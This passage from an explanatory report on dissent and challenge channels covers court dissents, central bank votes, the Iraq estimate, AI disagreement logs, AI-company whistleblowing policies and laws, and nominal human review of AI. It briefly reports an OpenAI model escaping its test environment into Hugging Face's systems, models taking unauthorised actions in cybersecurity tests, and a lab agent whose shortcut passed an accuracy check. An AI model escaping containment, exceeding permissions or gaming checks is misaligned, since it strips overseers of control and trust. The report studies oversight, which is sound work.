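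Dissents can also attract a higher court's attention. The Supreme Court agreed to hear 9.0 percent of the cases where an appeals judge had dissented, compared with 1.7 percent of the others. These figures aren't adjusted for differences between the cases, but other studies that make such adjustments have found a similar pattern. *Whistleblowing in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2014) compares such dissents to fire alarms, because higher courts have to wait for cases to reach them and can take only a few.

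### Minority votes at the Bank of England

The Bank of England publishes how each member of its Monetary Policy Committee votes on interest rates. In 2004 the economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen tested whether the minority's votes predicted the committee's later decisions, using a measure called skew:

skew = average interest rate members voted for − interest rate adopted

Suppose a nine-member committee keeps the interest rate at 4 percent, but two members vote for 4.25 percent. The average vote is about 4.06 percent, so the skew, which is the average vote minus the chosen rate, is about +0.06 percentage points. Gerlach-Kristen found that between 1997 and 2002 the skew helped predict the next change in rates, even after allowing for what financial markets expected.

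Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2012), in *Central Banks’ Voting Records and Future Policy*, extended the British data to early 2009 and added the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Sweden. Their model predicted each rate decision from the previous skew, the previous rate change, and market interest rates from the day before the votes came out. The skew added information in all five countries.

The researchers also looked at British meetings where at least a quarter of the committee voted to change the rate but the majority kept it the same. At the next meeting, the committee moved the rate in the minority's direction 54 percent of the time. By comparison, the committee changed the rate in either direction at about 31 percent of all its meetings, according to an earlier version of the paper, Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2010).

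Later research found similar patterns. *Predicting Bank of England's Asset Purchase Decisions with MPC Voting Records* (Neuenkirch, 2024) found that minority votes for more asset purchases, another way of stimulating the economy, made an increase at the next meeting more likely. *Central Banks Voting Records, Financial Crisis and Future Monetary Policy* (Horvath and Jonasova, 2014) found that votes predicted the next decision at every central bank in the study that was recognised as independent. At some banks, votes also predicted decisions further ahead, but not during the financial crisis.

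Dissenters may predict policy because they react sooner to news that everyone else accepts a month later, rather than because they persuade the majority. Poland's votes improved the forecast even though Poland published them only after the next meeting, so votes don't need to be public to predict policy.

Minority votes can also fail to predict later decisions. According to *UK MPC Official Bank Rate Votes*, four of the nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee voted for a cut in February 2026. In March all nine voted to leave the rate unchanged, and in April one voted to raise it.

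The 2010 version of the paper also simulated different kinds of committee. Votes carried more useful information when members formed their own judgements than when they deferred to a dominant chair. A record of disagreement is therefore less useful if people work out what their boss wants before writing their objections.

### The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq

On October 1, 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes, called a National Intelligence Estimate. Its summary said that most agencies believed Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed. A note in the summary directed readers to INR's objection, which was printed at the end of the summary.

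INR accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons, but wrote that the activities detected did not "add up to a compelling case" that he was pursuing a comprehensive programme. Most agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. INR relied on Energy Department experts, who considered the tubes poorly suited to centrifuges, and it thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. The Energy Department nevertheless agreed with the majority that Iraq had restarted its programme.

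INR also called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that this comment had accidentally ended up about 60 pages from the claim it disputed.

Few people who had access to the full estimate read it. In 2004 The Washington Post reported, citing congressional aides, that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the summary. White House officials said in July 2003 that President Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had not read all of it either. The public version, released on October 4, 2002, left out INR's overall objection and said only that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons.

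Congress authorised the use of force a week later. In January 2003 Bush told Congress that Britain had learned of Iraq's attempts to buy uranium in Africa, and the invasion began in March. Inspectors later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it.

The written objection didn't stop any of this, but it made it clearer afterwards who was responsible. In July 2003 the government declassified the estimate's summary, so the public could see which agency had disagreed and why. Officials could no longer plausibly claim that every agency had made the same mistake about the nuclear programme. In 2005 Thomas Fingar, who had been INR's deputy head when it dissented, took charge of producing national estimates.

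INR was right about one issue but had still accepted the mistaken judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The public didn't see its objection until nine months after Congress had voted. British ministerial directions work faster, because the minister has to take responsibility in writing before the spending goes ahead.

### Publicity and frankness at the Federal Reserve

The US Federal Reserve's interest rate committee names dissenters after each meeting but keeps transcripts of the discussion private for five years. It once kept them private indefinitely. Members knew that staff recorded meetings to help write the minutes, but thought the tapes were later erased. In October 1993 the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had transcribed the recordings and kept the transcripts. Under pressure from politicians, the Fed agreed to publish these transcripts and those of future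 meetings.

Researchers could now compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they knew others would read it. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) studied whether members became less willing to disagree aloud. Meade and Stasavage's 2004 working paper found that the change affected dissent on the current interest rate and on the committee's signals about future policy.

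Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to measure how much each member spoke and on which topics. After the change, meetings became less interactive and more scripted, and members talked more about numbers. The economy was also changing, which could have altered the discussion, so the researchers compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers have more reason to worry about their reputations.

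The newcomers began using more numbers and covering a wider range of topics in the opening discussion of the economy, which members could prepare for. In the less scripted debate about what to do, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Publicity seems to have made them better prepared but less willing to disagree.

To compare these effects, Hansen and colleagues measured whether other members later took up the topics that newcomers had raised. The newcomers became more influential, especially on Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the benefit from better preparation was probably at least as large as the loss of frankness. But they measured influence on the discussion, and the committee could have discussed better information and still made worse decisions.

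Even before the Fed began publishing verbatim transcripts, policymakers who disagreed often didn't show it in their votes. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025) analysed records of meetings from 1966 to 1990 in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*. A University of Texas at Austin summary of the research, *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), describes widespread disagreement behind a united front. Decisions followed the chair's preference much more closely than any other member's.

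### Recent dissents at the Federal Reserve

In July 2025 two Federal Reserve governors, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller, voted to cut interest rates by a quarter point when the majority kept them unchanged. No two governors had dissented at the same meeting since 1993. The committee made the same cut at its next meeting, in September, but the dissent may not have been the reason. Two days after the July vote, new figures showed that job growth had been much weaker than previously reported.

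In October the majority voted for another quarter-point cut, while Stephen Miran wanted a half-point cut and Jeffrey Schmid wanted none. The dissents cancelled out, so the skew was zero, the same as for a unanimous vote. In December Miran and Schmid dissented in the same directions, and Austan Goolsbee joined Schmid. When the committee left rates unchanged in January 2026, Miran and Waller voted for a cut. A divided committee can have the same average as a united one, so a record needs to keep individual objections and the reasons for them.

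Publicity may also encourage people to dissent. According to theories that Hansen and colleagues review, experts who are confident in their ability may exaggerate their differences with colleagues to look clever. At the time of the recent dissents, President Trump was publicly demanding lower rates and would soon choose a new chair. Waller was a candidate, and Miran had taken leave from his post as Trump's chief economic adviser to join the Fed. People can't tell from the votes alone whether the dissents were sincere. But Waller published his reasons in July, including signs of a weakening job market, so people could check them against the evidence.

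Recording individual votes can make committee members accountable for their judgement. In her *Annual Report to the Treasury Select Committee* (2026), Megan Greene of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee explains to Parliament how her view of inflation led to her votes over the previous year. If the main purpose is to inform outsiders, names may matter less. For several years the Czech central bank published how many members voted each way without naming them, and Horváth and colleagues found that these anonymous votes still helped predict its next decision.

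### Logging disagreements with an AI system

An organisation can keep a similar record of when overseers disagree with an AI system. Suppose the system rejects a benefit claim because the applicant's income seems too unstable, and a caseworker objects. The log entry might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The system rejected the claim on May 4. | A reviewer can find the case and see what the system saw. |
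| System version | Version 3.2, with the settings used that day. | Staff can check whether a problem began with an update. |
| Reason | The applicant is paid quarterly, but the system treated two months as having no income. | Reviewers can test the objection and find similar ones. |
| Outcome | A second caseworker agreed and approved the claim on May 9. | The organisation can tell correct objections from mistaken ones. |

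The log should include objections that the organisation overruled, and someone should update the recorded outcome if later evidence changes it. The log should also include the total number of decisions that overseers reviewed, because eighty objections could be a serious warning among 1,000 decisions but not among a million.

A log can reveal a problem that is too small for any one person to notice. Suppose 40 caseworkers each review 100 decisions a month and usually disagree with one. After an update, they disagree with an average of two. Even without the update, each caseworker would disagree with two or more decisions in about a quarter of months, so few would think anything had changed. But the total has risen from 40 to 80, which would almost never happen by chance if the caseworkers were objecting independently. If many of the new objections are about quarterly pay, the organisation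 also has a good idea of where to look.

Child welfare records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, suggest that people's disagreements with a statistical tool can reveal faults in it. Staff who screened reports of possible neglect or abuse saw a risk score from the tool, but a technical fault sometimes made it show the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. A sudden increase in overrides could therefore have been an early sign of the fault.

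Martha's Rule is a more recent example, although the early warning scores involved don't come from AI. Because hospitals recorded those scores alongside many of the calls, NHS England could count the calls about patients whose score would not have triggered an escalation. Knowing what each caller had noticed would also help explain why the scores missed these patients.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Organisations using these systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the logs must also record who verified the results. But the logging rules don't require an organisation to record that an overseer disagreed with a decision, or why.

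Busy overseers may not record their disagreements, as busy judges seem to do with dissents. If an entry takes five minutes, the overseers with the most cases will probably record the fewest disagreements, and a drop in entries could mean people are overworked. The software could fill in the decision and version automatically and ask only for a short reason. It should let people write the reason in their own words, because a fixed list may not include a new kind of error.

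### Using the log to judge staff

A manager could use the same log to rank overseers by how often they disagree with the system. Suppose two nurses each review 200 AI alerts. Because their patients are different, 20 of the night nurse's alerts are wrong but only 4 of the day nurse's are. If both nurses override every wrong alert and no others, the night nurse's override rate is 10 percent and the day nurse's is 2 percent. The ranking would make the night nurse look more difficult, even though neither nurse made a mistake.

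Once staff know about the ranking, they have a reason to stop recording disagreements. The Fed's experience suggests that newcomers may become especially cautious. The log would then contain fewer objections even if the system had not improved, and managers might take the drop as evidence that it had.

The organisation should therefore keep the log out of performance reviews and assess overseers by checking a random sample of their decisions. Reviewers may need an objector's name to ask questions, but line managers usually need only the totals for each system version and type of error. The NRC lets people who file objections decide whether to seek publication of their cases, and the organisation could give overseers a similar choice about being named. A manager who overrules an objection shouldn't have that choice, because the log has to show who took responsibility for going ahead.

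## Internal channels at AI companies and the laws behind them

People who work at AI companies can object to a decision to train or release a model, which is sooner than the nurses and caseworkers in earlier examples, who object to what a system does once it is in use. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published formal channels for such objections, but neither company guarantees the objector a ruling on whether a disputed release is safe enough.

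### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, applies to employees, interns and contractors. It distinguishes misconduct from AI safety concerns, which OpenAI handles differently. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, which includes intentionally violating the company's AI safety rules. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm its customers, other people or society.

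| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles it | An investigation team with no conflict of interest | The Compliance team, with subject matter experts |
| What they try to find out | Whether someone broke the law or company policy | Whether the right people are making the decision, with sufficient information |
| Target times | Acknowledgement in two business days and an update within 30 days | None stated |
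| What happens next | The investigator takes the findings to a manager, and they settle the outcome and any discipline | Compliance closes the concern or escalates it |

Compliance can escalate a safety concern to senior leadership, the board's Safety and Security Committee, or the Safety Advisory Group, which advises leadership on the risks of new models. Compliance tells the person who raised the concern when the review is over.

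Suppose a researcher thinks OpenAI's tests have underestimated how much a new model could help hackers. If the Safety Advisory Group hasn't seen the researcher's evidence, Compliance can send it to the group, which might delay or change the release. But if the group has seen it and leadership approved the release anyway, Compliance can close the concern without anyone deciding whether the researcher was right. OpenAI states that the process "is not considered a formal investigation". The policy doesn't provide for an appeal, or for a hold on the release during the review.

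The misconduct process is a resolution mechanism because someone must investigate and reach a conclusion. The process for safety concerns is a reporting mechanism, though it goes further than the State Department's Dissent Channel because Compliance must check how the decision was made. But an NRC panel would also have to examine the technical disagreement.

Staff can't always tell which process applies. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks, as an example of a safety concern, but an intentional violation of the same rules would be misconduct. A researcher who discovers that someone skipped a required test may not know whether it was deliberate, and that could determine whether there is a formal investigation. OpenAI asks staff to report possible misconduct even when they are unsure, so the researcher could reasonably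 report the skipped test as possible misconduct.

People can use either process anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance staff can send the filer questions through it without learning who the filer is. The policy prohibits retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but doesn't count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. A manager who lowers an objector's rating could call it performance management, and the objector would have trouble proving the real reason, as NRC staff did.

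The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, had criticised OpenAI's shorter 2024 policy and discussed its findings with the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the revised policy at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any leading AI company. But AIWI found no appeal route in the policy and no details on how independent Compliance is of executives, the legal department and human resources.

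Even a concern that reaches OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may not stop a release, because the company's leaders can override the group. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades AI companies on safety with the help of outside experts. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that OpenAI remove the leaders' override power.

### Anthropic's two routes

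Anthropic's main formal channel is for reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. It first published the procedure in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), unpublished internal policies covered other kinds of misconduct. Anthropic revised the procedure in February 2026 and posted the new version on March 24 (Anthropic, 2026). The revision added ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, so someone unsure about a skipped test can ask first before accusing anyone.

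The governance section of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, sets out what must happen to a report:

- Staff can report anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer.
- Anthropic must investigate promptly, correct any violation it confirms, and document the report and its findings.
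- The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those that Anthropic did not substantiate. It must hear promptly about any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk.
- If the report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer's own conduct, at least one board member must receive it. Under the December 2025 procedure, such reports went to the company's president.

This is a resolution mechanism, because Anthropic has to investigate and decide whether a violation occurred. Its independence is limited because the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and approves decisions to develop and deploy models. Staff can send a report to someone else, but that person may still have to rely on the officer's interpretation. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures.

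The bigger limitation is scope, because a release can be dangerous without violating the policy. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic commits to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Making fewer commitments leaves staff with fewer violations to report. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally.

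An employee who thinks a release complies with the policy but is still too dangerous has a second route. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that assesses its models and explains whether their benefits justify the risks. Before publishing each report, it must ask for internal feedback on weaknesses in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the feedback and decide whether the assessment is adequate. They send their decision and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

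This second route is a reporting mechanism, because nobody has to answer each objection. It also works somewhat like a recorded minority opinion, since the directors can read the objections that management overruled, though normally only after management has approved the report. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies already create, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

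Anthropic doesn't produce a full risk report for every new model, so the timing could be a problem for someone who objects to a particular release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports for making the company more transparent but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version and could notice if it left out an inconvenient result.

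### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other leading developers have published less. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, Google DeepMind pointed to Google's public code of conduct and said that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. It said these policies protected people who raised credible safety concerns even if nobody had broken a specific rule, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the policies. AIWI doesn't count the code of conduct as a published whistleblowing policy.

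xAI told the same survey that it had a policy but kept it private. According to its answers, the policy explicitly covered only violations of laws and regulations. An xAI researcher who thought a lawful release was dangerous would therefore have had no clear right to use it.

As of January 2026, Meta had not published its whistleblowing policy either. The Future of Life Institute later rated Meta's policy as reasonable but criticised the company for suppressing dissent. It cited the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director who wrote a critical memoir. After Meta invoked a non-disparagement agreement, an emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta's AI researchers could take the case as a warning, even though her book isn't a report about AI safety.

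The July 2026 index gave Anthropic a B for governance, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The governance category includes company structure as well as whistleblowing.

There appear to be no regular public figures on how often staff use these channels or what happens to their reports. In December 2025, AIWI wrote that Anthropic would be the first AI company to publish such figures if it chose to. Anthropic had shared some usage information informally during a review of its scaling policy with METR, which evaluates AI models.

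### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the first US state law written to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its protections cover employees whose work includes assessing or managing critical safety risks, so a product engineer who happens to notice a danger may not qualify. AIWI thinks OpenAI has gone further than the law requires by opening its anonymous channel to everyone.

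The law protects a covered employee who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises the threshold for such a risk, which is more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Reports of violations don't have to meet this threshold and could be the easier route, because the act also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

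Those developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. According to AIWI, they have to update the filer every month if there is an investigation, brief officers and directors every quarter, and remind employees of their rights every year. AIWI found no explicit commitment to any of these in OpenAI's policy, though the company may do them anyway. If a safety concern falls under SB 53, OpenAI may have to do more than it commits to in its policy.

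Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from August 2026, extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the act. The directive generally requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also go straight to a regulator. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the EU launched a secure reporting tool for AI in November 2025. The directive protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when a regulator has failed to act or the public is in imminent danger.

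Article 87 would help an employee who reports that a company never assessed a risk it was legally required to assess. It would be less useful to someone who thinks the company assessed the risk properly and then made a reckless but lawful decision.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more of these cases. It would protect AI workers who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes. Congress had not enacted either version by late August.

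| Law | What workers can safely report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Violations of the act, or danger from a catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| Article 87 of the EU AI Act | Violations of the AI Act | Applies from August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Not enacted as of August 20, 2026 |

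Sayidali and colleagues give an example of what the US bill would change. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and warned the government, because the danger might not have involved a legal violation or met SB 53's severity threshold.

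Congress could also weaken the state protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. The final wording would determine whether California's whistleblower rules survived.

These laws mainly protect the person who objects and, in California and the EU, require the company to respond. None of them guarantees an employee that someone independent will decide whether a model is safe to release.

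### Is open discussion enough?

OpenAI doesn't expect its formal channel to be the main way of raising safety concerns. It tells staff that these concerns are often best discussed during research, product development and launches, because resolving them can require a lot of context. A colleague who worked on the model can look into a surprising test result the same day, whereas a compliance officer might first need someone to explain the test.

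OpenAI also asks people who lose an argument to consider whether the decision was well intentioned, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." A company needs some way to end arguments, but a careful, well-debated decision can still be wrong. OpenAI's review of safety concerns would have difficulty catching such an error because the review focuses on how the decision was made.

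As at the State Department, informal discussion can leave out people far from the decision. For example, a contractor who tests models may not be invited to the launch meeting.

AIWI advises AI company staff to consult an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern internally. It points out that an employer's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable, and that a company's lawyers have a duty to the company. US law can also give more protection to people who report outside the company. The Supreme Court has ruled that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, don't protect someone who has reported to their employer but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

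According to SEC statistics cited by AIWI, about 75 percent of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, compared with 95 percent of those who experienced retaliation. These percentages describe different groups, so they don't show how much internal reporting raises the risk of retaliation. If both described the same population, people who first reported internally would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as everyone else. Part of the difference may also reflect secrecy, because an employer can't retaliate against someone whose report it never learns about.

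A case at OpenAI shows why staff may not trust a promise of protection. In January 2026 the company fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned feature for erotic conversations in ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation. The public evidence doesn't show who is right, so colleagues deciding whether to object have to guess whether she was fired for objecting.

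Pressure from employees has made it easier to speak out after leaving a company. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and published its first whistleblowing policy that October. Anthropic now promises not to use such agreements in ways that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI said in the 2025 survey that it used non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides had agreed to them. It still prohibits staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

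### Resignations and public protest

Some employees object by leaving. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He accused AI companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe.

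The two researchers' statements provide some support for the companies' argument, because both still worked at Anthropic when they made these criticisms in public, which is hard to imagine at many employers. But senior researchers with rare skills are probably safer than most staff, and freedom to criticise a strategy doesn't give them the power to change it.

Neither company's formal channel seems suited to an objection like Coxon's. OpenAI's Compliance team could find that the right people had chosen the strategy with enough information, and Anthropic's investigators could find that the strategy complied with the scaling policy. Nolan doesn't report whether Coxon raised the issue internally before he left. Resigning let him put the objection in his own words, but he gave up his job and whatever influence he had inside the company.

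Other employees have protested together without leaving. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Their numbers probably gave them some protection, as with the State Department staff who signed the 2017 travel-ban memo.

There is little public evidence that an internal objection has changed the release of a particular model. Companies rarely explain why they delayed a model or added a safeguard, so successful objections could easily stay hidden. In the closest recent case, which concerned training, Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, partly in response to growing concern among staff. The incidents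 gave both companies a strong reason to pause, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. The pauses also didn't stop all new work, and on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

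## Telling a working channel from a symbolic one

A channel can become symbolic, existing mainly for appearances, even if an organisation creates it in good faith. The organisation can satisfy the outsiders who asked for the channel and never find out whether it works. The usual statistics may not reveal the problem, because they cover only the decisions that somebody challenged.

### How a channel becomes symbolic

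The best-known theory of how this happens comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they argued that organisations adopt many of their offices and procedures because the law, the professions or public opinion treat them as proper. Having them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve the work.

Official procedures often don't fit what staff do every day. Managers can then keep the procedure and let the work go on separately, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They also avoid inspecting the results closely, because that would put the mismatch on record and imply that they distrust their colleagues. People assume that everyone is doing their job properly. Meyer and Rowan call this confidence "in no way fraudulent", and think it may even get the best efforts out of people whose official rules don't suit their work.

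A challenge channel could become symbolic in the same way. Imagine that a regulator asks a hospital how nurses can object to its AI alerts. The hospital creates a form, which satisfies the regulator. The forms go to the compliance office, which deals with the regulator, while a separate technical team sets the alert thresholds. Compliance acknowledges every form and sends managers a quarterly summary. Two years later, the technical team has changed the thresholds six times without reading any of the forms, though nobody has lied or neglected their duties.

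Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mostly where outsiders can't easily judge the results. A customer can inspect a car, but it is harder to tell how well a school has taught its graduates. Challenge channels are more like schools, because people don't complain about errors they haven't noticed. The paper is a theoretical argument, however, and doesn't measure how common decoupling is.

Courts can worsen the problem by giving legal weight to symbolic channels. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in a 2016 book that US employers responded to civil rights laws by setting up grievance procedures, which their lawyers then presented as evidence of compliance. Judges came to accept that evidence. Since 1998, an employer has been able to defend itself against some harassment claims partly by showing that it had a complaints procedure and that the employee unreasonably failed to use it. The oversight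 duties in the EU's AI Act could develop similarly if regulators treat a named overseer and a stop button as sufficient proof of oversight.

A channel that never changes a decision may still be worth having. The people interviewed for Harrison's 2018 review of the NRC's processes thought so, because the agency valued giving its staff a formal way to express a view and get a response. That is a good reason to keep a channel, but it doesn't make it an effective check on decisions. Harrison also identified two failures the NRC had to avoid. Someone might not raise an objection that ought to change a decision, or they might raise it without changing the decision.

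The NRC had little data on either failure. Harrison compared people's complaints about the processes with the agency's tracking records and confirmed that cases were slow, but could not test the other complaints from those records. NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic organisation and the Food and Drug Administration's drug centre had no performance measures for their own channels apart from surveys.

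### Human review that approves everything

Companies and governments often promise that a person will review what an AI system does. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) call this oversight "nominal" when the reviewer has an approval prompt or a pause button but lacks the information or control to use it well. They suggest this is common partly because developers can add a confirmation prompt more easily than they can provide a usable account of what an agent has done.

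In one example, a system of five AI agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to produce two city names. A user who approves the answer without reading the messages has technically reviewed it, and may get the blame if it is wrong.

An overseer who reads only the answer can also miss a serious mistake. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on fruit fly data. One agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average those figures across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the result passed the laboratory's accuracy test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they traced the agent's steps.

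Reviewers may also get worse over time. Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review can become "procedural theater". In earlier research, Spatola found that people relied more on systems that gave them direct answers, and that this made them worse at spotting even obvious errors later. An organisation that tests its reviewers only when it introduces a system could miss this decline.

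The best-known allegations of rubber-stamping concern US health insurers. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal Cigna records, that the company's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month.

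Cigna disputes this account. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the company called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits that followed misunderstood how PxDx works. In its formal answer to one lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies both that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law.

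No court has yet decided who is right in that case. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of it to continue, but a judge at this stage considers only whether the claims are plausible, as Courthouse News explains. The judge dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx hadn't evaluated their cases. The two sides were still gathering evidence when they filed the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August, which asked for more time.

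If the 1.2-second figure is accurate, the doctors can't have exercised much individual judgement. The denials weren't necessarily wrong, since a simple rule might have sorted most of the claims correctly. Review time is therefore a useful warning sign, but it can't show how many errors got through.

Targets can discourage reviewers from using the authority they have. Cigna's records listed a "handle time" for each type of task. According to a ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, the company said this was the average time its medical directors took, but a former reviewer and others said it was the most they were supposed to take. ProPublica also reported that the pharmacy chain Walgreens stopped considering speed in pharmacists' performance reviews in 2022, after some people alleged that doing so could lead to dangerous mistakes.

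A lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care they should need. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, they had little room to disagree with the prediction, whatever their formal authority. UnitedHealth has said that it doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions. A judge ordered the company to hand over documents about nH Predict in March 2026, according to Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, describes the case as unresolved.

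### Why reversal rates mislead

Few people appeal when a Medicare Advantage insurer denies a request for care. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, and they often require approval before a patient receives care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), which uses data that insurers must report to the government, found that they denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7 percent of the total. Only 11.5 percent of the denials led to an appeal, but the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those they reconsidered.

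These figures cover all decisions, not just those involving AI. The high reversal rate may mean that insurers refuse a lot of necessary care. But KFF points out that some original requests may have lacked the right documents, in which case the first decision could have been reasonable given what the insurer had.

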